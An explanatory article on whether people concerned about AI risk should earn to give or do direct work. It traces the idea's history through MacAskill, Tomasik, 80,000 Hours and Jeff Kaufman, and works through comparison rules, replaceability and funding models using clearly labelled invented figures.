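# Earning to give versus direct work in AI risk careers

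## The two routes and how they are compared

Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job than one otherwise would in order to donate a large part of the income. Direct work means working on a problem itself. For someone worried about large-scale harm from advanced AI, direct work includes researching how to keep AI systems safe and under human control, working on government policy, running an organisation whose staff do these things, and choosing which projects receive grants. The people and organisations doing this work make up the AI safety field. Much of the field depends on donations, so a person who wants to help can either join it or pay for others to join it.

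The idea of earning to give predates concern about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, an online guide from a careers charity, traces it to John Wesley, the eighteenth-century founder of Methodism, who preached that people should earn, save and give as much as they could. It also cites Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile manufacturing so that Karl Marx could write *Das Kapital*. The modern version is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time.

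The guide defines earning to give as taking a job that pays more than the person would otherwise have earned, and that they believe is morally neutral or positive. They then donate a large share of their total salary, typically 20 to 50 per cent, to organisations they think are highly effective. A teacher who gives away a tenth of her pay is not earning to give by this definition, because she would have taught anyway.

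### Who gives the advice and who pays for the work

Most of the published reasoning about this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that publishes career guides, advises people individually and runs a job board. Giving What We Can, another organisation in the movement, asks people to pledge 10 per cent of their income, over their working lives, to the charities they think most effective. Plenty of people in direct work take this pledge, including many of the staff of 80,000 Hours, so a fair comparison cannot assume that direct workers donate nothing.

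The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The new name reflects the growing role of other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion during 2026 to technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field. Smaller sources include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give.

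The main adviser, 80,000 Hours, is not independent of the main funder, Coefficient Giving. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career profile from 80,000 Hours, discloses that Coefficient Giving is the charity's primary funder and used to employ the profile's author. This gives the charity some reason, perhaps unconscious, to share its funder's views, including the view that staff are scarcer than money. The advice isn't necessarily wrong, but agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

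### The comparison rule

The simplest way to compare the two routes is by salary. *Earning to give*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes this approach. If someone in a lucrative career could earn enough to pay for at least one charity worker as competent as herself, donating looks at least as good as direct work.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, is the standard example. 80,000 Hours compares a Google engineer who earns $250,000 and gives away half with a charity chief executive who earns $65,000. The engineer's donation would cover nearly two such salaries and leave him $125,000 to live on. But 80,000 Hours concedes that there may have been no good chief executives in Kaufman's areas of interest who were waiting for funding. A donation that covers a salary adds a worker only if a suitable person exists and will take the job at that salary.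 Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on a system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and he and his wife now expect most of the good they do to come from their work.

The extra donation that earning to give allows should be compared with the person's donation-equivalent in the direct job, not with the salary. The donation-equivalent is the yearly donation at which an organisation would be indifferent between the money and having that person rather than the next-best candidate. Earning to give does more than direct work when the extra donation exceeds this figure, and less when it falls short.

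"Extra" here means the amount donated beyond what the person would give from the direct job's salary. The rule also assumes that the higher-paid job itself has no effect on AI risk, which is roughly true of many jobs in finance or medicine. If the job does have an effect, as one at an AI company may, the comparison has to include it, whether good or bad.

80,000 Hours advises people to find out their donation-equivalent by asking organisations. For example, someone who could donate $30,000 a year can ask an organisation whether it would rather have that money or have her on its staff, donating nothing. In its guide, 80,000 Hours admits that people cannot always ask so bluntly, and that those early in their careers can hardly judge how good they will become at direct work. Employers answering a related question in surveys gave figures for recent hires of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and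 sometimes millions, but people disagreed about what those answers meant.

80,000 Hours' 2019 notes, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, give a formula for what a hire adds. This value is the extra good the organisation can do with the person on its staff, minus the salary, the value of the managers' time the person takes up, and any other costs of hiring. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone else, the formula also subtracts what that person would have added, calculated the same way.

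That last subtraction depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so the first surgeon's choice of career saved fewer than a hundred lives. Similarly, a researcher who joins an AI safety organisation adds less than the whole of her research if a good rival was next in line. Replaceability favours earning to give because her donations are much harder to replace. Few people give away 30 per cent of their income, and if she did not, most likely nobody else would give the same sum.

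The argument shows only that a person's true contribution is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, the organisation may find nobody else at the salary offered, in which case the post would stay empty without that person and their full contribution counts. Even where there is a runner-up, the first choice is probably better at the job, sometimes by a wide margin.

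The gain from a hire also depends on what the runner-up does next, which an employer thinking only of its own work will leave out. If she soon finds equally useful work at another organisation, the field has gained nearly the full value of the newcomer, and the employer's figure understates the good done. If she goes back to an ordinary job because the field has no post for her, the field has gained only the difference in value between the newcomer and her. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many good applicants are without posts at the time, and that has varied.

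Personal fit has the opposite effect to replaceability. The better suited someone is to a job, the more she outperforms the next candidate, and the higher her donation-equivalent. 80,000 Hours uses made-up figures to show how large this effect can be. Three possible hires produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best hire's work is worth only 36 per cent more than the second's, but she adds five times as much.

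That ratio can mislead, though, because the comparison rule uses the difference between candidates. The difference between the best and the second is $40,000 with or without subtracting the manager's time, since both use the same amount of it. Fixed costs matter when the runner-up is not worth hiring. If the only alternative were someone who produced $80,000, the organisation would do better leaving the post empty, and the best candidate's donation-equivalent would be $50,000 instead of the $70,000 gap in output. In practice the costs also vary somewhat, since a trusted and independent hire may need very little management and a bad one a great deal.

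### An invented example

This example uses invented figures and ignores tax. A programmer has offers from a software company for $300,000 a year and from an AI safety organisation for $120,000. At the company she would donate 30 per cent of her pay, or $90,000. At the safety organisation she would keep to a 10 per cent pledge and donate $12,000. Earning to give would therefore increase her donations by $78,000 a year.

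The safety organisation estimates that a year of her work would do as much good as a $400,000 donation, and a year of another applicant's work as much as a $330,000 donation. Either hire would cost $120,000 in salary and $60,000 in managers' time. After those costs, she would add $220,000 and the other applicant $150,000, so her donation-equivalent is the difference, $70,000. This is $8,000 less than she would donate by earning to give, but that gap is far smaller than the likely error in the organisation's estimates.

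Small changes to the story give very different answers:

| Case | Donation-equivalent | Extra donation | Which does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $70,000 | $78,000 | Earning to give, barely |
| There is no other suitable applicant | $220,000 | $78,000 | Direct work |
| She fits the job better (work worth $500,000) | $170,000 | $78,000 | Direct work |
| She fits the job worse (work worth $350,000) | $20,000 | $78,000 | Earning to give |
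| She lives on the same amount in either job | $70,000 | $180,000 | Earning to give |

In the last case she keeps $108,000 in both jobs and donates everything above that, so the extra donation equals the full difference in pay. Her frugality matters as much as her ability. She can predict her own side of the calculation fairly well because she knows both salaries and can decide how much to give. The other side consists of an employer's guesses about her and someone she has never met.

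The employer's answer also depends on how much it needs money. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants will ask for an enormous sum before it gives up a good employee, because another million dollars would make little difference to its work. 80,000 Hours noted that such an answer reflects a low value on extra donations to that organisation as much as a high value on the employee. The programmer can give her money to someone who needs it more, so the donation-equivalent should be measured in dollars given to the best use she can find. This also makes the rule usable for government jobs, where the employer doesn't take donations. The donation-equivalent is then the donation elsewhere in the field that would do as much good as she would do in the post.

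A calculation for a single year leaves out how flexible each route is and whether people keep to their plans. A donor can move her money when a better project appears or when she changes her mind about what is most urgent, while a researcher has spent years training in one approach. 80,000 Hours thought this flexibility could raise the expected value of donations several-fold. But people's intentions fade. After five years among well-paid colleagues, the programmer may no longer give away 30 per cent of her income, and a public pledge or friends who also donate are only partial protection. Direct work carries less of this risk because doing the job is itself the contribution.

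### Funding-constrained and talent-constrained

Discussions of the choice often focus on whether a field is "funding-constrained" or "talent-constrained". EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* explains the terms with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. The talent-constrained organisation has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable to hire. The funding-constrained one has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and has had to turn away good applicants. Most real organisations lie somewhere between them.

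The terms "funding-constrained" and "talent-constrained" describe a rate of exchange between money and people. A field is funding-constrained if it would gain more from extra money than from extra suitable people, at the amounts being compared, and talent-constrained if it would gain more from the people. One more researcher may be worth more to a field than $100,000 but less than $2 million, so the same field can be talent-constrained in one comparison and funding-constrained in another. The article that did most to spread the second term was 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). In it, Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, acknowledged that "there's always some conversion rate between money and talent". He called a cause talent-constrained if an extra paid worker would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary.

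Under a later definition, from 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), an organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by doing so than by earning to give. This definition is flawed because it also depends on what the applicant could earn elsewhere. In the article's own counter-example, one organisation needs a chief operating officer, and the best candidates could earn very high salaries elsewhere. Another needs a community organiser, whose skills are paid little in the private sector. Even if the two hires would do equal good, the second organisation counts as more talent-constrained because its candidates could donate less. The comparison rule avoids this by treating the donation-equivalent and the extra donation separately.

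A simple model shows how the rate of exchange moves. It is an illustration only, and nobody should take it as a measurement of the AI safety field. Suppose that the field's output depends on the number of people in it, L, and the dollars it has to spend in a year, M, as follows:

output = L^a × M^b

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponents a and b represent how strongly output responds to each ingredient: 1 per cent more people raises output by about a per cent, and 1 per cent more money raises it by about b per cent. One extra worker therefore raises output by about a × output / L, and one extra dollar by about b × output / M. Divide the first quantity by the second and the output cancels:

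value of one extra worker, in dollars = (a/b) × (M/L)

If a equals b, the value of an extra worker is the money per person. In a field with $100 million and 1,000 people, an extra worker is then worth $100,000 a year. If the field grows to $1 billion and 2,000 people, the figure rises to $500,000. Each person becomes five times as valuable relative to a dollar, with no change in ability, because money has grown tenfold while the number of people has only doubled.

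Now suppose that the extra worker is paid an invented salary of $100,000 out of the field's money. In the smaller field, her work is worth exactly her salary, so there is no net gain from hiring her. In the larger field, the net gain is $400,000 a year. A person who could donate an extra $150,000 would therefore help the smaller field more by donating and the larger field more by working in it. The same person with the same two job offers should choose differently in the two cases, only because other people have given the larger field more money.

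The answer is just as sensitive to the exponents, which are assumptions. If money matters twice as much as people (b = 2a), perhaps because the research needs a lot of computing power, the values fall to $50,000 and $250,000. If people matter twice as much as money, the values rise to $200,000 and $1 million.

One objection is that a field with $500,000 per person should raise salaries until enough people come. Vipul Naik suggested in 2014, according to the EA Forum entry, that organisations complaining of a talent shortage might just not be paying enough. The objection has force, but higher pay works slowly and costs more than it seems to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more. It has to raise everyone's pay to be fair, and the ten rises add up to a full salary, so the eleventh person costs about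 twice what each of the others used to. Some skills also take years to learn, whatever the pay.

80,000 Hours added that research on ill-defined questions is very hard for an employer to monitor, so a high salary may buy very little progress if the researcher does not care about the answers. Together, these reasons explain why a worker's value can stay well above the going salary for some years, but they do not show that the gap must last.

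### Where the model breaks down

The model uses a single number, L, for all workers, as if they were interchangeable. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd observed that researchers on the same pay can differ several-fold in the number of papers they produce. Workers also do different jobs, and a field can have too few of one kind and enough of another. The model can accommodate this if each kind of worker has its own number and exponent.

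Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 people in the field with $1 billion are experienced research leaders, and that they account for a quarter of the exponent a. Under the formula, one more research leader would then be worth $5 million a year, and one more person of any other kind about $385,000. These numbers are invented as well, but they show how far the average of $500,000 can be from the value of a particular kind of person. This is presumably why 80,000 Hours came to recommend naming the specific skills a field lacks instead of talking about "talent" in general.

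Organisations also need more than people and money to grow. One with both applicants and cash may still be unable to grow because nobody has time to manage new staff, or nobody is sure what they should do. In 2018, several organisations told 80,000 Hours that they were short of neither funding nor skills. An organisation can also be short of both, for instance if its plan needs many expensive staff with a rare skill. A model that includes only people and money cannot account for either case.

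Money also arrives in large grants, while the formula assumes that it comes a dollar at a time. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its main AI safety portfolio, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A recent grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research into making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Adding a grant of that size to the invented field of $1 billion and 2,000 people would raise the value of a worker from $500,000 to $580,000. But most of the money would sit with a single organisation. A small group elsewhere that could not pay its rent would still be unable to, and a donor who rescued that group might do far more good than the average implies.

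The average is least informative about a single applicant, because it describes an extra worker whom the field has already managed to put to use. 80,000 Hours put the usual success rate at between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire as normal would turn most people away. Until she has an offer, the programmer in the example has only a chance of being worth her donation-equivalent. However, applying takes little effort, and she may learn the one figure she cannot work out alone, which is how much better the employer thinks she is than the next candidate.

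She also needs to know the rate of exchange when she will be ready to work. Someone who could start next month can use today's rate, but a student with five years of training ahead needs the rate that will hold after other donors have given or withdrawn their money and everyone else who heard the same advice has acted on it.

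## The promotion of earning to give, 2006 to 2014

The people who first promoted earning to give believed that charities had plenty of willing workers but too little money to hire them. MacAskill (2013) described the charity sector this way in *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*, an article for Quartz. If he was right, people with high earning power should usually donate. He and his colleagues offered little evidence on whether work on AI risk was also short of money rather than workers.

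### From Unger to 80,000 Hours

The philosopher Peter Unger came close to the idea of earning to give in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*. *History of "Earning to Give"* (Kaufman, 2012) reproduces the passage, in which Unger imagined a law professor who could leave her university for a corporate firm, earn far more and give most of it to save distant children's lives. He thought it seriously wrong for many able academic lawyers not to do this, and thought much the same of economists and scientists. He added that young philosophers should look for work in better-paid fields. Unger compared the corporate job with a pleasant academic post rather than a job at a charity, so the passage is more about how much comfortable people should sacrifice than about which career does the most good.

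In high school, Brian Tomasik belonged to a club that sold pizza to raise money against hunger. Each sale brought in about $150 and took five to seven hours of the members' combined time. A friend's father earned roughly $100 an hour, and Tomasik wondered why the club did not just ask him for an hour and a half's pay. He developed this thought in an essay, *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006), which is the oldest developed statement of the case for earning to give that Kaufman could find.

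Tomasik based his case on replaceability, but he also saw a complication. If all charities rank applicants in the same order and have a fixed number of posts, a strong newcomer who takes a job ultimately displaces the weakest person who would otherwise have found a post, because another charity will hire her immediate rival. The newcomer may be much stronger than the person she displaces.

In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Todd (2012) called this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect" and criticised the simple argument for ignoring it. The flaw was therefore known before the argument reached most of its audience. Tomasik also lost confidence in the argument. In comments dated March 2014 on another of his essays, *Making Money Making Change*, he doubted that jobs were as replaceable as he had suggested. He still thought that people considering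 low-level charity jobs should probably earn to give instead if they could earn a lot harmlessly.

MacAskill and Todd launched 80,000 Hours in 2011 and at first called earning to give "professional philanthropy". Kaufman found the name misleading and asked for alternatives in August 2012. Tomasik suggested "earning to give".

### MacAskill's premises

The fullest academic defence of earning to give is MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, published online in June 2013 and in a journal issue in 2014. MacAskill imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could either work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a job that would pay an average of $150,000 a year over her career, donate two-thirds and live on the same $50,000. He defended the "Weak Claim" that philanthropy through a better-paid but morally innocuous career is typically preferable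 to a career in the charity sector. A career is morally innocuous if there is no strong moral reason against it apart from its consequences.

His four arguments for the claim were as follows:

- **Pay.** Sophie's $100,000 would cover the salary of a charity worker in her place and of a second one.
- **Choice of charity.** Money can go to almost any cause, while a worker is lucky to find a post at the best charity. MacAskill cited an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
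- **Changes of mind.** Over thirty years Sophie will learn which problems matter more than she thought, and a donor can switch more easily than a doctor.
- **Replaceability.** If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement nine, her own contribution is one life a week.

MacAskill combined these into a single estimate, using figures that he considered conservative. The donor pays for two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of the good she would have done in the charity job would happen without her:

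(2 × 10) / (1 − 0.5) = 40

A typical graduate would thus do 40 times as much good by donating.

The pay premise looks plausible, at least for people who can get the jobs. MacAskill admitted that reliable figures on lifetime earnings were hard to find because salary rankings don't account for people who drop out of a profession. He was less careful in Quartz, where he called lifetime earnings of over $10 million "typical" in finance, compared with $2.5 million in the charity sector. A graduate deciding whether to apply needs an average that includes people who never get into banking or leave after three years.

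Hiring someone also costs more than their salary. Tomasik pointed out that employers pay payroll taxes and office costs, and that good charity workers would often be doing something useful anyway. In his example, a donor gives one charity $40,000 to hire Bob, who produces 1.3 units of good a year there but would otherwise have produced 1 at a second charity. The second charity replaces him with Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing for others. The total rises from 1 to 1.9, so the donation adds 0.9 units, less than the 1.3 Bob produces.

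Most of MacAskill's estimate of 40 comes from the factor of ten, which is the weakest part of the estimate for someone who already cares about AI risk. It assumes that the donor chooses her charity carefully and the worker doesn't. The factor doesn't apply to someone choosing between working at an AI safety organisation and funding the same one, and without it the estimate falls to 4. The argument from changes of mind is stronger. But donors need to know where to give, and Tomasik thought that people could sometimes learn this best by working on the problem. He left his job at Microsoft after four years partly because he had too much to study before he could donate well.

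The remaining 4 depends on a queue of good applicants for two reasons. Sophie is easy to replace only if someone nearly as good wants her job, and her donation creates two new workers only if two more suitable people are available to hire. Many well-known charities probably did have such queues in 2013, but MacAskill gave no evidence about small research fields, where there might be only dozens of useful candidates.

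80,000 Hours later said that anyone who uses replaceability to conclude that a job does little good should do a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors.

### Bankers in the press

The publicity focused on finance. In late 2011, during the Occupy protests against Wall Street, MacAskill gave a talk at Oxford titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker". His Quartz article appeared on 27 February 2013, and the public radio programme The Takeaway covered it the same day in WNYC's *Want to Give Back?* (2013).

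The best-known account is *Join Wall Street. Save the world.*, which Dylan Matthews wrote for The Washington Post on 31 May 2013. He opened with Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm. Trigg lived with three roommates, walked to work and gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which estimated that $2,500 could save a life. He said he could save many more lives by donating half of a finance salary than he could on an academic's pay.

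Matthews also applied the argument to very high earners. Toby Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can, had promised to give away £1 million over his life. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $5 billion in 2010. If Paulson kept $30,000 a year and gave away the rest, he could save about 3,000 times as many lives in one year as Ord would in eighty. The arithmetic is sound, but hardly anyone choosing a career can expect Paulson's income.

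Matthews reported that neither MacAskill nor Ord thought earning to give was the best choice for all or even most people. Both planned to continue their advocacy, and MacAskill said he shouldn't work in the City of London himself because he could influence people. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on famine had persuaded Trigg and many of the others, called earning to give more ethical than his own career. Readers could easily conclude that 80,000 Hours wanted most of them to become bankers.

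MacAskill later accepted part of the blame. *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that he admitted pushing the idea so heavily had been "a marketing strategy". But the charity had also believed that a large proportion of people should earn to give.

### Who paid for early work on AI risk

MacAskill described his argument as almost completely neutral between causes, so it applied in principle to AI risk. The best-known organisation working on the problem was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It relied on private donations, including small gifts from people who followed Yudkowsky's writing and large ones from rich technologists such as PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and, later, Jaan Tallinn.

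In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky advised people to find out what they were best at. He said those best at the mathematics of AI should work for the institute, and those best at investment banking should work on Wall Street and send the institute as much money as they could bear to. Yudkowsky was telling people to specialise, which is a milder position than MacAskill's Weak Claim that donating would typically do more good.

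Yudkowsky also saw why money cannot always replace a worker. Tomasik's essay includes Yudkowsky's version of an old puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour serving soup to the homeless when she could work an extra hour and pay someone else to serve for five, along with his answer to people who think such trades always work. He points out that hiring strangers means training them, watching them and checking their results, and that the employer often can't trust them enough for the arrangement to be worthwhile. These difficulties are greater for research on a new, poorly defined problem than for serving soup.

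Tomasik made a similar distinction between causes. He thought the case for earning to give was very strong where an established charity could use more money to hire people who were eager to start, but that in a fringe field a donor might find nobody to hire except herself, or only people who would have to leave other valuable work. AI risk before 2014 had features of both. The Singularity Institute needed donations to pay its staff, but few people had tried to do the research, and a donor could not count on finding more of them.

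Direct work could also bring in money. Tomasik attributes a $10 million donation that Elon Musk announced in January 2015 to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to the groundwork of others. Someone giving $100,000 a year would need a century to match that. Few books have such an effect, and Musk might have given without this one, but the case shows that a researcher's value to a small field can include the donors she persuades.

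The donors covered in newspapers mostly gave to causes other than AI risk. Trigg and Kaufman both gave to malaria prevention, although Kaufman and his wife took part in LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. The publicity is therefore better evidence that people would earn to give than that earning to give helped reduce AI risk.

### Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise

Before Kaufman joined Google, he and Julia Wise gave to the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America from 2008 to 2010, when their joint income was below $100,000 a year. He joined Google in April 2012 and, according to Giving What We Can's *Jeff Kaufman*, did so to earn money to donate. The couple told Matthews that they had lived on $10,000 in 2012. They had moved in with Kaufman's family, and in 2010 they had budgeted $38 a week each for nonessentials.

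They pledged 30 per cent of their income, aimed for 50, and publish what they earn and give. From 2012 to 2022 they gave between 41 and 54 per cent a year. In 2014 they gave about $129,000 from an income of $256,000, close to the $125,000 that 80,000 Hours compared with a charity chief executive's salary of $65,000. In 2021 they gave $400,000 from an income of $782,000, enough to cover six such salaries.

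Kaufman told a radio station in December 2022 that the couple had donated about $2 million over 13 years, about half of it to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. At $5,000 per life saved, he estimated that this half had saved around 200 lives. 80,000 Hours reports that he is proud of the figure. His estimate depends on the accuracy of GiveWell's, but few careers allow an estimate that outsiders can check so easily.

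Kaufman left Google in January 2017 for Wave, a company that built software for sending money by mobile phone, and returned that September. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) explains that by then he thought earning to give was probably not where he could do the most good, but that he had found no other option that suited him. So for his last five years at Google, Kaufman, the movement's standard example of earning to give, saw it as his best available option rather than the best in general.

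He gave several reasons for leaving in June 2022. Effective altruism had substantially more money than before, so his donations mattered less compared with other work. He had also long been sceptical of efforts to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), because people working on them could rarely tell whether they were making progress. By 2022 he thought this had changed in several areas, especially preventing catastrophic pandemics. The Observatory also offered him an in-person job in Boston that used his skills.

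The couple's accounts show that their donations averaged about $277,000 a year from 2018 to 2021 and about $77,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, a fall of about $200,000. By the comparison rule, Kaufman's move did more good if his work on pandemics was worth over $200,000 a year more in donations than the next-best candidate's would have been. He has not published an estimate of that difference. He also gives up more for the work than the drop in donations, because in 2025 he declined $61,000 of his salary, which the couple count as a gift to his employer.

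Their giving also illustrates MacAskill's point about flexibility. It moved from Oxfam to malaria charities, then partly to organisations that build up effective altruism, and their 2025 list includes the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. Kaufman could redirect the money without changing his job, and he changed fields only once.

### Harmful industries

MacAskill's Strong Claim went further than the Weak Claim. It held that donating through a morally controversial career, such as one at an oil company, is often preferable to donating through an innocuous one that pays less. He argued that if Sophie turned down the oil job, someone else would take it and the company would emit as much carbon dioxide as before, so her taking the job would help the people she donates to without leaving anyone worse off. Even if her job did change who gets hurt, as with speculation on wheat prices,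 he thought she might still be justified if she did not intend the harm and the good was much greater. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as drug dealing.

MacAskill's main historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly. An employee who did the same would soon lose the high salary she took the job for, and an employee who is better than her replacement would be will usually make the company better at whatever it does, including the harmful part. MacAskill thought Sophie might manage to cause less harm than her replacement without giving up income. This is possible in some jobs, but he gave no evidence that it is common.

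A man who had spent three decades on Wall Street replied to MacAskill in Quartz's *Don't come to Wall Street for the money*. He argued that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give more to charity than they had ever made to undo the damage they had done. He thought that someone in finance could do more good by reforming it from within. A post for Practical Ethics raised the worry that donors feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share the blame for it with many colleagues.

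80,000 Hours no longer accepts the Strong Claim as practical advice. It says that doing harm for the greater good is almost never a good idea, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it had once promoted. Tomasik warned that some employers' direct effects might significantly detract from the good that an employee's donations do, and he included software and hardware companies that speed up AI among them.

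### Fading commitment and character

MacAskill took seriously the risk that donors would burn out in jobs they disliked, fail to get lucrative jobs, or absorb their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggested that they join a community of like-minded people, visit the projects they funded, and announce their plans so publicly that backing out would be embarrassing. They could even sign a legally binding deed. Tomasik recommended a donor-advised fund, an account in which the money already legally belongs to charity but the donor can still recommend who receives it and when.

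MacAskill also replied that weakness of will in some young people doesn't make charity work the more ethical career. That defends his ranking of careers, but a graduate choosing between them still has to account for her own weakness of will, and MacAskill agreed that she should lower her expected donations accordingly. If she has only an even chance of still giving after ten years, her expected donations after that are about half of what she planned. 80,000 Hours now says it was initially very worried that people would stop giving, but has since seen many keep to their plans. It gives no figures, and it is more likely to hear from donors who continued than from those who stopped.

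A few days after the Washington Post article, *New York Times* columnist David Brooks objected to earning to give on grounds of character. *Mother Teresa on Wall St* (Maital, 2013) discusses his column. Brooks worried that daily work gradually changes people, so someone who joins a hedge fund to fight malaria may come to resemble her colleagues. He feared that focusing one's life on distant strangers could weaken attachments to people nearby. He also disliked the idea of treating oneself as a means of moving money from the rich to the poor.

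MacAskill's paper, published the same week, already answered part of this. Engels hated the job that paid for Marx's work, and MacAskill thought keeping it showed more integrity than refusing it would have. Engels's example counts against the claim that such work must corrupt, but he was only one man, and an unusually determined one.

People who tried earning to give had mixed experiences. Tomasik enjoyed programming at Microsoft and found that arguing about philosophy there strengthened his friendships. Earning to give was a relief to him because he preferred mathematics to the political activism he had expected to take up out of duty. He also describes another donor, Simon K, who gave up earning to give mainly because he could not stay passionate about business work that had little to do with altruism, doubted that the organisations he believed in could use much more money, and found it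 hard to socialise with colleagues who did not share his values.

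## The turn to direct work in 2015

By 2015, 80,000 Hours wanted far fewer people to earn to give than it had a few years earlier, but much of the public still thought earning to give was its main advice. MacAskill tried to correct this in July with a post for 80,000 Hours. He had polled four staff members, including himself, about altruistic people who had a degree from a good university and were willing to consider any career. He asked what share of them should make earning to give their long-term plan, "at this point in time, and on the margin".

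Benjamin Todd answered 20 per cent, MacAskill and Roman Duda 15, and Robert Wiblin 10, so the median and the mean were both 15 per cent. MacAskill warned that this was only a straw poll, meant to correct a misconception rather than settle the question.

The wording excludes many people. Someone who would be miserable in research or politics is not open to every career path, and someone who takes a well-paid job for three years to learn a trade is not earning to give in the long term. MacAskill still recommended consulting to graduates who did not know what to do, and they could donate while they learned. He also thought that far too few altruistic people outside effective altruism considered earning to give.

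He gave several reasons for the lower figure. Effective altruist organisations generally reported that they were shorter of talent than of money. Some individual donors could already pay several salaries. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over 30 to 40 years and would need capable people to spend it well. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) were putting millions into AI safety, which had been an extremely niche area two years earlier.

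MacAskill gave no figures for what the organisations had reported. He also argued that earning to give was unlikely ever to be the best option for most people, because there are many more careers of other kinds. That argument is weak, since the number of different careers does not determine how many people each can usefully take. He acknowledged that the talent shortage might be temporary, because new activities in small fields such as AI safety could absorb much more money.

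### Hurford's reply

On 17 August 2015 Peter Hurford replied in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*. Hurford, who was involved with the fundraising group Charity Science, suggested that about 50 per cent of the movement, and perhaps as many as 80 per cent, should earn to give. He argued mainly that direct workers need funding that somebody has to provide.

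A short formula captures his reasoning. Suppose that everyone in the movement either donates or does direct work. Each direct worker needs c dollars a year for her salary and programmes, and each donor gives d dollars. If a share e of the people donate, the budget balances when:

e × d = (1 − e) × c

which gives e = c / (c + d). The table applies the formula to Hurford's figures.

| Case | Money needed per direct worker | Donation per donor | Share who should earn to give |
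|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation, low donations | $2,500,000 | $9,500 | 99.6% |
| GiveDirectly (low estimate), high donations | $40,000 | $56,000 | 42% |
| Typical charity post | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| Typical charity post, donations as in 2014 | $50,000 | $16,500 | 75% |

The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, had 25 staff and could use at least $1 million more. Hurford used GiveDirectly's figures to put the share of donors at 29 per cent, but it should be 42 per cent, because a donor who gives $56,000 supports 1.4 workers and is therefore one person in every 2.4. He also overstated the average donation needed for a 15 per cent share, which he put at over $330,000. The formula gives $283,000, which is still far more than almost anyone was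 donating.

The result depends heavily on how much people donate. People earning to give had told 80,000 Hours that they gave an average of $13,000 in 2013 and expected to give $56,000 within three years. A follow-up with fewer people found an average of $16,500 for 2014. An 80,000 Hours employee replied to Hurford that most of these people were early in their careers and some were still in college, so the averages might be too low by a factor of ten.

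Another commenter was puzzled that the argument seems to support earning to give more strongly the worse people are at it. The formula does have this feature, because smaller donations mean more donors are needed to pay each worker. But it only calculates how many donors are needed to balance the budget. The comparison rule is for judging whether a particular person's donation would do more good than her work.

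The formula's larger weakness is that it leaves out money from other sources. If only 15 per cent of people earn to give, and they donate $50,000 each, they cover about 18 per cent of what the other 85 per cent need, if each needs $50,000. Foundations, governments and universities would have to pay the remaining 82 per cent. Good Ventures alone might be able to supply much of that, and an academic or civil servant needs no donations. One commenter who allowed for such careers arrived at 25 to 50 per cent. So Hurford and 80,000 Hours could both have been right about the people they had in mind, depending on how much other funders would pay.

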